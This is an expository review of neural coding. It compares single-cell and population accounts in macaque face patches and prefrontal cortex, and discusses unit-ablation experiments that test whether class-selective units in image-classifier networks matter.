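These results support both a population account of identity and a single-cell account of features. Nobody can tell from one cell's response which face the monkey saw, but a short formula describes most of that response. In the same study, an artificial network trained to recognise 500 people developed a similar code, although nobody had given it the face space. The axis model explained 80 per cent of the variance in the network's final-layer units, and the exemplar model explained 67.5 per cent.

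The formula depends on the coordinates, however. Most of the 50 dimensions involve several parts of the face, because principal components analysis groups whatever varies together. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* used realistic pictures of macaques with the eyes, mouth, head and body exchanged between individuals. It found that neurons in AM and a neighbouring patch mostly followed local features, with very little selectivity for combinations. A linear code predicts this, because each feature adds its own contribution to the response. But in Chang and Tsao's coordinates, a cell that followed only the eyes would appear to respond to a mixture of several whole-face dimensions.

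A cell also doesn't keep one axis throughout its response. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* compared the axes that face cells use for faces and for other objects. At first the axes agreed and mainly separated faces from non-faces. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the axes for faces switched. A label such as "the cell for this axis" should therefore also specify when in the response it applies.

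### Bowers's objection about unfamiliar faces

Chang and Tsao concluded that the face patches contain no detectors for particular individuals. Bowers objected that the monkeys had never before seen the faces they were shown, and that no theory predicts that a monkey has a neuron for a human it doesn't know.

The objection is right about what grandmother-cell theories claim, but the results are still relevant. In Bowers's version, a grandmother cell also responds weakly to faces similar to the familiar one. Its firing should therefore increase as unfamiliar faces become more like that face, so unfamiliar faces can reveal such a cell. Chang and Tsao's exemplar model allowed a cell's firing to peak at a face they had never shown, and it still fitted worse than the axis model.

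This reply has a gap, because a cell whose firing depends only on distance from a preferred face would look like an axis cell if that face lay far outside the tested region. If the preferred face is 2 units away, moving 1 unit at right angles to its direction increases the distance to √5, or about 2.24, a change of 0.24. If it is 10 units away, the same step changes the distance by only 0.05, while a step straight towards it still changes the distance by 1. The exemplars in Chang and Tsao's model could be at most twice as far from the average as a typical human face, and the face of a monkey's cage-mate might well lie further out.

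She, Benna and colleagues, including Tsao, tested familiar faces in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024). According to the paper, the axis code had previously been examined only for unfamiliar faces. The monkeys saw 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces mixed with 36 that they knew from daily contact or from at least a month of daily pictures and videos. The researchers recorded from AM and two other patches, one in the perirhinal cortex, which is important for visual memory, and one at the tip of the temporal lobe.

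Axes fitted separately to 36 familiar and 36 unfamiliar faces explained the responses equally well. In AM and the perirhinal patch, a cell's two axes were similar at first but then diverged, from about 105 milliseconds in AM and later in the perirhinal patch. The familiar faces that drew the strongest responses were often in the middle of the cell's original axis, which a general strengthening or weakening of the response cannot produce. Silencing the perirhinal patch did not remove the change in AM.

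This is fairly good evidence that these patches have no separate set of cells dedicated to familiar faces, since the same cells represented familiar and unfamiliar faces with a graded code. It is less decisive about what the late code is. The comparison used 20 features, so each familiar axis had 20 weights fitted to only 36 faces, and a formula with that much freedom may fit responses that are partly specific to individuals. She and colleagues speculate that the changed axes help a network settle into a stored pattern for each remembered face. Cells for individuals could also exist downstream, and Chang and Tsao point out that such cells, like the Aniston neurons of the hippocampus, could obtain identity from the axis code.

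### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Face cells add features together, but prefrontal neurons often combine task variables in a way that addition cannot reproduce. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, examined what such responses are good for by analysing recordings of 237 neurons from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. The pictures came from a set of four, so there were 12 possible sequences. In one version of the task, the monkey then saw a second sequence and reported whether it matched. In the other, it saw three pictures at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. The 12 sequences and two task versions gave 24 conditions.

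Many neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations of the task, the first picture and the second picture. A neuron might fire when a certain picture came first in the recall version but hardly at all when it came first in the recognition version. Averaging over conditions can completely hide such a preference. Suppose a neuron fires for a flower in one version of the task and for a car in the other. Its average rate is the same in both versions, so a researcher who looked only at averages would call it unselective for the task. But someone who knows from other neurons that the picture is a flower can tell from this neuron's firing which version the monkey is doing.

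Rigotti and colleagues tested this idea by altering the recorded responses so that no neuron's average response differed between versions of the task. A decoder, a statistical procedure trained to identify conditions from neural activity, could still tell the versions apart using the whole population, and its accuracy rose as they added neurons. They found the same result for each picture.

### Exclusive or

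The advantage of nonlinear mixing is easiest to see with two variables that are each either 0 or 1. Let *a* be the rule indicated by a cue and *b* the picture on the screen, and suppose the monkey must respond when exactly one of them is 1. This function, called exclusive or, describes any task in which a cue reverses the correct answer to a picture.

| a | b | ab | Correct answer | a + b − 2ab |
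|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear readout compares a weighted sum of the neurons' activity with a threshold. With one neuron for *a* and one for *b*, no choice of weights works. For any weights, the sums in the two middle rows have the same total as the sums in the first and last rows. But the middle sums would both have to be above the threshold and the other two below it, which would make the middle total larger. Adding a neuron that responds to *a* + *b* doesn't help, since the readout can already form that sum. But a neuron that fires only when both are 1 supplies the product *ab*, and the readout a + b − 2ab gives the correct answer in all four cases.

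*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains this gain through dimensionality, the number of coordinates needed to specify the population's responses. With neurons for *a* and *b* alone, the four conditions lie in a plane, and a linear readout can make 14 of the 16 divisions of four points into two groups, all except exclusive or and its opposite. The third neuron moves one point out of the plane, which allows a linear readout to make all 16.

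The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. If neurons only added up the effects of the task version, the first picture and the second picture, their responses to the 24 conditions would span at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 dimensions. There are about 16.8 million ways to divide 24 conditions into two groups, and a standard counting theorem implies that a linear readout in 7 dimensions could make fewer than 5 per cent of these divisions. If the responses filled all 23 dimensions that 24 points can span, a linear readout could make every division. Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality from the number of divisions a linear readout could make using the recorded activity. The estimated dimensionality was close to the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made mistakes. The pictures could still be decoded on the mistaken trials, so the monkeys had apparently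 not just forgotten what they saw.

That result shows only a correlation between nonlinear mixing and behaviour. A lapse of attention could have lowered the dimensionality and separately caused the mistake.

The neuron for *ab* also shows that selectivity can be both mixed and sharp. It responds to just one of the four conditions, like a unit in a local code for combinations. Four such neurons, one for each condition, would make every division of the conditions possible. But a readout that learned to recognise *a* when *b* is 0 would learn nothing about the neurons that are active when *b* is 1. With a separate neuron for *a*, the readout would also work when *b* is 1, without further training.

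Training seems to shift the prefrontal cortex between these regimes. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed monkeys over several days as they learned a complex task. At first, activity was high-dimensional, and single cells responded to random, nonlinear mixtures of task variables. Activity then became low-dimensional and more orderly, which helped the animals apply the rule to new pictures. High dimensionality is therefore not always a sign of a good code, and Rigotti and colleagues' result may depend on how their animals had been trained. The prefrontal cortex also contains selective neurons. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports neurons that responded only to a number or only to a decision, alongside neurons that mixed the two.

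The face patches, where cells mostly add features, may need less nonlinear mixing. In simulations by Chang and Tsao, a simple network identified faces better from exemplar-tuned units than from axis-tuned units when the face space had few dimensions. Above six dimensions, the two did about equally well. When the network had only ten input units, axis-tuned units did better above three dimensions. A space of realistic faces has enough dimensions for a linear readout to separate individuals.

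### Neurons without clear tuning

A neuron can improve decoding even if its average response is the same for every stimulus. Suppose a tuned neuron fires 10 spikes for one stimulus and 12 for another, plus a random fluctuation of up to 3 spikes either way. A count of 11 could come from either stimulus. A second neuron fires 10 spikes for both stimuli, plus the same fluctuation as the first neuron, so by itself it carries no information about the stimulus. But subtracting its count from the first neuron's count removes the fluctuation and identifies the stimulus, because the difference is 0 for the first stimulus and 2 for the second.

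In *The role of untuned neurons in sensory information coding*, Joel Zylberberg showed in theory how untuned neurons can contribute and found that they improved decoding from recordings in mouse visual cortex. In *Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles*, Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues (2017) recorded many prefrontal neurons at once while monkeys remembered a location. They then searched for the small groups of neurons from which the location could best be decoded. These groups often included neurons with little selectivity of their own, which helped because their fluctuations were correlated with those of the other neurons.

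Discarding unselective neurons before an analysis can therefore remove useful information. This does not mean that the second neuron in the example represents the stimulus. Its large negative weight in the decoder serves only to cancel noise and does not indicate a preference. If a later brain area used the same subtraction, holding this neuron at a constant firing rate would impair recognition, even though the neuron would score zero on any selectivity index.

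### The population doctrine

The population doctrine holds that the basic unit of computation in the brain is a population of neurons, rather than the single neuron of Barlow's neuron doctrine. Saxena and Cunningham argue for it in *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019), drawing on research into correlated fluctuations, decoding, how population activity changes over time, and artificial neural networks. Donald Hebb proposed in the 1940s, before the doctrine had its name, that assemblies of cells work together. For decades most electrodes recorded one neuron at a time, and the idea became testable once researchers could record large numbers of neurons simultaneously.

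The doctrine covers claims of different strength. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes mixed selectivity, a property of single neurons, from properties of the population, such as the subspace from which a variable can be read linearly and the path that activity follows through the space over time. Evidence for one does not establish the others. For instance, mixed selectivity makes it hard to interpret neurons one at a time, but leaves open whether population activity follows any simple path. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* emphasises that the population's properties also depend on whether each neuron mixes variables linearly or nonlinearly, and finding this out requires examining single neurons.

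A more basic objection is that the brain may not use the information an experimenter can decode from it. Rossion and Taubert (2017) raised this objection in a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper. They noted that spoken words would produce different patterns of activity in a monkey's auditory cortex, and a decoder could probably reconstruct the words, but nobody would conclude that the monkey's neurons explain how humans understand language. They also asked whether a 50-dimensional space built from pictures of round fruit would have given equally good results. Finally, they cited an experiment in which destroying the cortex around the superior temporal sulcus, where many face cells lie, left monkeys with only a small deficit in recognising individual faces but a severe one in judging gaze direction. Bowers, who disagrees with them about grandmother cells, accepts their point about decoding.

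The fruit question applies less to the faces made for each cell, because the prediction that specific, very different pictures would produce the same response could easily have failed. Those tests still concern only what drives the cells. She and colleagues cite experiments in which electrically stimulating face patches changed how monkeys perceived faces, which is evidence that the patches matter for perception. But stimulating a whole patch does not show whether later areas read positions along axes. Testing that would require moving the population's activity along one chosen direction, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the animal's judgement changed as predicted.

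In a brain-computer interface, the experimenter chooses the formula that converts activity in a monkey's motor cortex into the movement of a cursor, so the readout is known and what it extracts does control the cursor. *The geometry of cognition* describes how such devices can test whether the structure of a population limits learning. In a 2014 experiment by Sadtler and colleagues, monkeys quickly learned a new formula if it relied on patterns of joint activity that their neurons already produced, but learned poorly if it required new patterns. Although the experimenters had found the existing patterns by statistical analysis, these patterns really did constrain what the animals could do with these neurons over a few hours.

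## The 2018 ablation experiments on class-selective units

Recordings of face cells and prefrontal neurons show what information a population carries, but not what would happen if one of the neurons were missing. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that silencing a single neuron in a living brain is technically difficult. But in an artificial network, a researcher can hold any unit at zero, present the same pictures again and see which answers change.

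Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind removed units from image classifiers. They reported that networks that performed worse on new images depended more on individual units, and that a unit's class selectivity barely predicted how much removing it hurt performance. Different experiments support the two findings, so either could hold without the other.

### Networks that memorise

The group used three kinds of network. The first had two hidden layers between its input and output and was trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The second, an eleven-layer convolutional network, sorted the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The third had fifty layers and sorted the photographs of ImageNet into a thousand classes.

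Morcos and colleagues shuffled a share of the training labels to produce networks that could not generalise. Shuffled labels have no connection with the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. They expected memorising to use more of a network's capacity than learning a rule, so that removing any one part would be more likely to do damage.

They then removed units in ten different random orders and tracked accuracy on the training pictures. In the MNIST network they removed units from every hidden layer, and in the two larger networks only from the last three layers. Accuracy always began near 100 per cent and ended at chance. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels, although those with more shuffled labels did not always lose it sooner than those with fewer.

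Shuffled labels force a network to memorise, so this comparison might not apply to normal training. The group therefore trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, varying only the starting weights, the order of the pictures and the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. The five networks that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst, and across all 200, robustness fell as error on new pictures rose. The networks formed clusters, but the relationship also appeared within them.

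Robustness to ablation also roughly predicted a network's accuracy on new pictures. The researchers measured robustness by the area under each ablation curve, which is larger for a network that keeps its accuracy as more units are removed. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 combinations of training settings, this area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures. When the researchers drew 48 combinations at random and chose the one with the largest area, they got the most accurate of the 48 only 13 per cent of the time, but one of the top five 83 per cent of the time.

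These strong correlations do not show that dependence on a few units causes poor generalisation. The group varied the learning rate among the 200 networks so that they would differ in quality. An unsuitable learning rate could both worsen generalisation and concentrate information in fewer units, without either effect causing the other.

### What "single directions" covers

Morcos and colleagues define the "single directions" in the paper's title as the activation of one unit or of any linear combination of units. The ablations removed only single units. To test other directions, the group added random noise to all units at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation, which pushes the activation vector in a random direction. Among the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, those trained on shuffled labels were again more sensitive. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels were thus more fragile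 both along the units' axes and along random directions, so the finding gives no reason to prefer directions to neurons as units of explanation.

Damage from removing a unit also does not show that information lies along that unit's axis. In the graded code described earlier, which represents colour and shape along diagonal directions, the red square is (0, 1) and the blue circle is (2, 1). Setting the first unit to zero turns both into (0, 1), so the network can no longer distinguish them, even though neither unit represented colour or shape alone.

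### Dropout and batch normalisation

Morcos and colleagues tested dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step and so might prevent dependence on a few units. They trained MNIST networks with 10, 20 or 30 per cent dropout, and these networks tolerated the loss of that share of their units. When more units were removed, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels.

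The group's explanation is that a network can keep working under dropout by storing the same information in several units, and that training produces only as many copies as dropout makes necessary. If two units store the same information, removing 30 per cent of units at random eliminates both about 9 per cent of the time, while removing 80 per cent eliminates both about 64 per cent of the time.

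Batch normalisation had a broader effect. It rescales each unit's input during training to keep the input's average and spread steady from batch to batch. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were much more robust to ablation than those trained without it. Their feature maps were also much less class-selective but carried more mutual information about the class.

A unit can be less selective and still carry more information about class, like the earlier example that responds to five of ten classes. Batch normalisation seems to favour units that separate groups of classes over units that respond to only one.

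### Selectivity and the harm from removal

To relate selectivity to importance, the group removed one unit at a time and recorded the change in the loss on test pictures. The loss measures how far the network's answers, including its confidence in them, are from the correct ones. The group then calculated the rank correlation between the units' selectivity and the increase in loss when each was removed. This correlation is 1 if removing a more selective unit always raises the loss more, −1 if it always raises the loss less, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

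On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the effect of ablating it was 0.095, and ablating many highly selective units had almost no effect. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units each. In a single network of that size, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in eight.

On CIFAR-10, the correlation between a feature map's selectivity and the harm done by removing it was −0.428, so removing a more selective map tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for nearly all of this negative relationship, and later layers showed none. On ImageNet, too, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

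Mutual information predicted importance poorly too, apart from some relationship in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 networks.

Other properties may predict a unit's importance better than selectivity does. Barrett and colleagues call the summed size of a feature map's weights one of the best predictors, citing research on pruning, which shrinks a network by removing unneeded parts. In the experiments of Morcos and colleagues, this sum was uncorrelated with selectivity on ImageNet and negatively correlated with it on CIFAR-10.

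The size of a single connection's weight is also an imperfect guide to its importance. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked individual weights by size and by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25 per cent. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10 per cent, so size predicted importance only weakly. This is not a replication of the 2018 experiments, because a unit has many incoming weights and keeps working when it loses one.

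### Whether selectivity does harm

Morcos and colleagues also suggested that highly class-selective units "may actually be harmful" to a network's performance. They based this on two findings. More selective units did not tend to be more important, and networks with batch normalisation were less selective.

A negative correlation between selectivity and importance is not evidence that selective units harm performance, because removing a harmful unit would improve the network. Suppose that removing three units with selectivity indices of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 raises the loss by 3, 2 and 1 per cent respectively. The rank correlation is −1, even though all three units improve performance.

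The argument from batch normalisation is also weak because the method changes much else about training besides selectivity, so its benefits need not come from having fewer selective units. To test whether they do, researchers would have to change selectivity and keep the rest of the training the same, as Leavitt and Morcos later did.

Measuring overall loss also makes selective units look less important. A unit with an index of 1 already outputs zero for every class but one, so setting it to zero can affect only that class, or one image in a thousand on ImageNet. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the importance of individual units in CNNs via ablation*, measured accuracy class by class and found larger effects. However, Barrett and colleagues report only a weak correlation, about 0.22 in magnitude, between a unit's selectivity and its largest effect on any class.

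The group presented harm as a possibility and called for further work to test it. They also warned that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading. The weaker result, that selectivity does not predict importance, is enough to support this warning. If it holds, a researcher who studies the most selective units has no reason to think the network depends on them more than on the rest.

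### Two copies of one unit

A more general objection is that redundancy can hide a unit's importance when researchers remove units one at a time, as with the duplicated cat unit described earlier. Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten equally common classes, five of animals and five of vehicles. The two copies of the cat unit, A and B, each have an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for everything else. Unit C, which has no copy, has an activation of 1 for vehicles and 0 for animals. The next layer classifies a picture as a cat when A + B exceeds a threshold, and without C it misclassifies every vehicle as an animal. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for two possible thresholds.

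| Units removed | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 10 |
| B only | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| C only | 50 | 50 |

With a threshold of 0.5, as in the earlier example, removing units one at a time suggests that only the less selective unit C matters. Raising the threshold to 1.5 doesn't change the intact network's answer to any picture, but removing either copy then makes the network miss every cat. The harm from removing a single unit therefore depends on how the next layer combines the copies, which no index of the units' own responses can detect.

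Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, discuss a pair of units that duplicate each other. Both count as important when measured by mutual information, although the network could do without either one if the other's outgoing weights were adjusted. They also cite an experiment by Meyes and others on an MNIST network, in which removing two units together often did more harm than the total from removing each one separately.

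Morcos and colleagues found that networks that generalise well can lose many units with little effect, which makes this objection to their own test of selectivity more serious. Removing one unit from such a network will change the loss very little, so the test ranks units by small differences. Those differences may reflect which units have copies rather than which information the network uses.

### Ranking units within a layer

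To reduce this problem, Amjad and colleagues removed many units in succession, starting from the top or the bottom of a ranking. They trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). They averaged over 50 networks for each set-up, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

They treated each unit as either on or off and ranked the units by mutual information and by a measure they call Kullback-Leibler selectivity. If T is the state of the unit and y a class, then

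KL selectivity = the maximum over all y of D(P(T | y) ‖ P(T)).

D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the unit's behaviour for one class differs from its behaviour overall. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for only one class scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while a unit that is on for five scores 1 bit. Mutual information is higher for the second unit, because it averages the divergence over all classes instead of taking the largest.

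When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, removing those with the least mutual information with the class first did more damage than removing units at random. This resembled the DeepMind group's result. The difference was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in networks trained with dropout. The least informative units were mostly in the first hidden layer. Each carries little information about the class, but the second layer gets all its input from the first.

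Ranking the units within each layer reversed the result. In networks with ReLU units, removing the units with the most mutual information or the highest KL selectivity generally did more harm than removing units at random, and removing the lowest-ranked units generally did less. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, where removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity did more harm than random removal.

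This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. Suppose three units in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them one at a time lowers accuracy by 4, 5 and 6 points. Three units in the second layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. The rank correlation is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six units. The networks of Morcos and colleagues had the features that produce this pattern, since selectivity increased with depth on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet while removing units in early layers did the most damage.

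Simpson's paradox cannot fully explain the −0.428, however. The DeepMind group found a negative relationship within early layers and none within later ones, whereas the paradox would require positive relationships within layers. Differences between the networks may explain the rest. Amjad and colleagues tested no convolutional networks and found only a weak relationship in networks with batch normalisation, which the DeepMind group used in its convolutional networks. Amjad's group also removed units cumulatively, so their experiments could detect dependence on information that several units share.

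Their CIFAR-10 networks provide real examples of such sharing. In the fourth hidden layer, which had 500 units, the network could still classify until they had removed about 250 of the highest-ranked units. Yet 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. The third hidden layer had much less redundancy. Removing about 70 active units made classification impossible, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

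Other experiments with sets of selective units have given mixed results. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a vision network in which researchers silenced groups of face-selective units. Recognition of a category suffered more when those units had responded more strongly to it, with a correlation of magnitude 0.61. The magnitude was still 0.54 when the researchers silenced only the most face-selective 1 per cent of units in each layer. But Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) report in *Much Easier Said Than Done* that ablating highly selective units caused only small deficits, and only in some cases.

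### Deleting units from AlexNet and VGG-19

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) repeated the single-unit experiment on two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19. They focused on fc6 and fc7, two fully connected layers near the output with 4,096 units each. For each of the 1,000 categories, they used the five pictures on which the network performed best and measured the percentage change in the loss after deleting a unit.

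Deleting a unit usually did slight harm. In AlexNet, the median rise in the loss was 0.053 per cent for fc6 and 0.064 per cent for fc7. Deleting more selective units tended to do less harm in both layers of both networks. A second measure of selectivity, based on how few pictures activate a unit, gave similar correlations.

| Study | Network and layers | Rank correlation of selectivity with harm |
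|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | MNIST network, hidden layers | 0.095 |
| Morcos and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network, across layers | −0.428 |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, fc6 | −0.43 |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, fc7 | −0.09 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, fc6 | −0.32 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, fc7 | −0.10 |

The agreement is only partial, although Leavitt and Morcos count this as a replication. The relationship was clearly negative in fc6, whereas the DeepMind group had found no relationship in the later layers of its networks. Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training may be responsible. Pooling across layers cannot explain these correlations, since they come from within single layers.

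The experiments also compared very selective units with somewhat less selective ones. The median index in fc6 and fc7 of AlexNet was about 0.9, and the researchers' example of a non-selective unit scored 0.71. With 1,000 categories, even a unit that responded equally to 100 of them and to no others would score 0.82.

Some of these units do meet the stricter test for harm. In fc6 of AlexNet, deleting any one of 597 units from the more selective half, or 29 per cent of that half, reduced the overall loss. But deleting such a unit typically raised the loss for the category it preferred and lowered it for the others. The gain for other categories is partly a result of selecting units whose deletion reduced the total loss, because if the total falls while one category gets worse, the others must improve overall. The damage to the preferred category is more informative, because it shows that these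 units helped the network recognise what they responded to. All of these effects were tiny, and they may not hold for harder pictures, since the researchers used only pictures that the networks recognised well.

When Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once, networks that kept both more and less selective units classified better than networks left with only one kind. Someone relying only on the single-unit results might have kept just the less selective half and ended up with a worse network.

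### Selectivity for other features

Morcos and colleagues cautioned that their results might not extend from classes to other features, and experiments by Ukita in 2018 suggest that they do not. Ukita examined orientation selectivity, the preference for edges at a particular angle that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex. According to Leavitt and Morcos, this selectivity correlated with how well convolutional networks generalised, and ablating highly selective units reduced accuracy more than ablating less selective ones. Amjad and colleagues add that this difference appeared in shallow layers, while ablations in deeper layers had little effect overall.

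Ukita's result is compatible with the negative correlation on CIFAR-10. Like the curve detector mentioned earlier, an early-layer unit that detects edges at one angle may have class selectivity near zero, and removing it may impair the recognition of many classes at once. Such a unit could be important because it is selective for edges. Testing this would require measuring both kinds of selectivity in the same units.

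The kind of generalisation matters too. The DeepMind group tested its networks on new pictures from the same source as the training pictures, and left the harder case of systematically different pictures to later research. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) studies one such case, in which a network must recognise a type of object from a viewpoint missing from that type's training pictures. A unit selective for the Ford Thunderbird helps with this only if its response to the car stays about the same from every viewpoint.

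The paper therefore scores a unit by the geometric mean of its selectivity for one property and its invariance to the other. A unit with a selectivity of 0.9 and an invariance of 0.1 scores 0.3, while a unit with 0.6 on both scores 0.6. On this account, selectivity helps a network generalise only in units that are also invariant. The class selectivity index cannot identify these units because it averages a unit's responses over all the pictures of a class, which hides how much the responses vary with viewpoint.

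## The bed unit and the dispute over object detectors

Morcos and colleagues judged each unit by how much removing it raised a network's loss across all classes combined. A few months later, Zhou and colleagues at MIT and Harvard also removed single units, but recorded the damage to each class separately. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and waterfalls, and tested it on 200 new photographs of each kind.

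Their first example is unit 115, one of 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer. The photographs that activate it most strongly show beds, although the training labels named only scenes. Removing this unit lowered the network's accuracy over all scenes from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

### Why the average hides the damage

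Every class has the same number of test photographs, so the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in the 365 classes. A loss of 23 points on youth hostels lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points, and a loss of 15 points on bedrooms lowers it by 0.04. Even if a network went from recognising every bedroom to none, its overall accuracy would fall by only 100/365, or 0.27 points.

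About half of the net loss in accuracy came from two of the 365 classes, youth hostels and bedrooms. The test set has 200 photographs per class, or 73,000 in total, so a drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of 146 correct answers. Youth hostels account for 46 of these and bedrooms for 30. The share is approximate because the published accuracies are rounded, and the true net loss could be anywhere between 73 and 219.

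The bed unit is not an extreme case. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered the network's accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also made it worse at recognizing fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

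Chance could explain some of these drops, since the worst of 365 results will look bad even without a systematic effect. If removing a unit changed 20 of the 200 answers in every class at random, with gains as likely as losses, the net change in a class would have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 photographs, which is 2.2 points. The worst of 365 classes would typically drop by about three standard deviations, or nearly 7 points. Drops of 23 or 50 points are much larger, but a unit whose worst drop is 5 points may have no special connection with that class. In the published examples, the classes that lost accuracy also match what the units respond to, whereas the few classes that improved slightly had no obvious connection with it.

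### Selective units and the worst-hit class

Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. For each class, they repeatedly removed the remaining fifth-layer unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class. Accuracy on the targeted class averaged 50.6 per cent before any removals. It fell by an average of about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, so removing ten of the 256 units eliminated roughly four fifths of the network's correct answers for that class. Removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference.

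The random comparison is necessary because other ablations also damage classes unevenly. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that when 10 or 25 per cent of the filters in one layer of VGG-19 were removed, some classes lost much more accuracy than the average and others improved. Uneven damage alone is therefore not evidence that a unit specialises in a class. Zhou and colleagues also compared units with random directions in activation space and found that the units had more class-specific effects.

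Their most important result for the earlier dispute is that removing units with a higher class selectivity index tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the class that suffered most. The first finding agrees with the DeepMind experiments. Both can be true because overall accuracy averages over all classes. For example, in a network with ten equally common classes, a drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only a tenth as much.

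| Unit | Accuracy lost when it is removed | Overall drop | Drop in the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to one class | 40 points in that class | 4 points | 40 points |
| Responds to three classes | 15 points in each of the three | 4.5 points | 15 points |
| Responds to all ten classes | 6 points in each of the ten | 6 points | 6 points |

When removed, the most selective unit ranks last in overall damage but first in damage to a single class. This pattern follows partly from the definitions, since removing a perfectly selective unit can harm only one class. But the definitions do not determine the size of the damage, and the measured drops were often large. The strength of the relationship is less certain, since Zhou and colleagues call it particularly strong while Barrett and colleagues report only a weak correlation.

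A unit's selectivity also helps to predict which class is harmed most by its removal. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, using units from three AlexNets. For units from two further networks, it was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing. It was still wrong for most units, so knowing which classes a unit prefers is often not enough to identify the class its removal will harm most.

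These results qualify the 2018 finding without refuting it. Zhou and colleagues accepted the result for overall damage but disagreed with the warning that studying highly selective units may mislead. The warning is fair for a researcher who wants to know which units the whole network depends on most, but it is much less convincing for one who wants to know how the network recognises bedrooms, since the bed unit is an obvious place to start.

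The experiments also give no reason to think a network needs such specialised units. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to every convolutional layer, the network classified scenes about as well as before, but removing single units did less damage to particular classes. Applying dropout to half of the fifth layer's units during training reduced that damage much further and lowered accuracy by 2 per cent. Fourth-layer units then became more important to particular classes, so the specialisation had partly moved down a layer.

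### Snow, trees and ski resorts

Three of the same researchers later made a broader case for explaining networks through single units. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 scenes. They labelled each unit by comparing the parts of a picture where it was most active with the parts showing a known object, material or colour. They then measured how much removing each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer harmed recognition of each scene.

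Their main example is the ski resort class. The four units that mattered most for recognizing it responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers measured how accurately the network distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes, weighting the two groups equally so that guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 scenes |
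|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important to ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes behaved similarly. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its score to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training pictures and measured the damage on different ones. Using the same pictures for both steps would partly select units whose removal happened to lower the score on those pictures.

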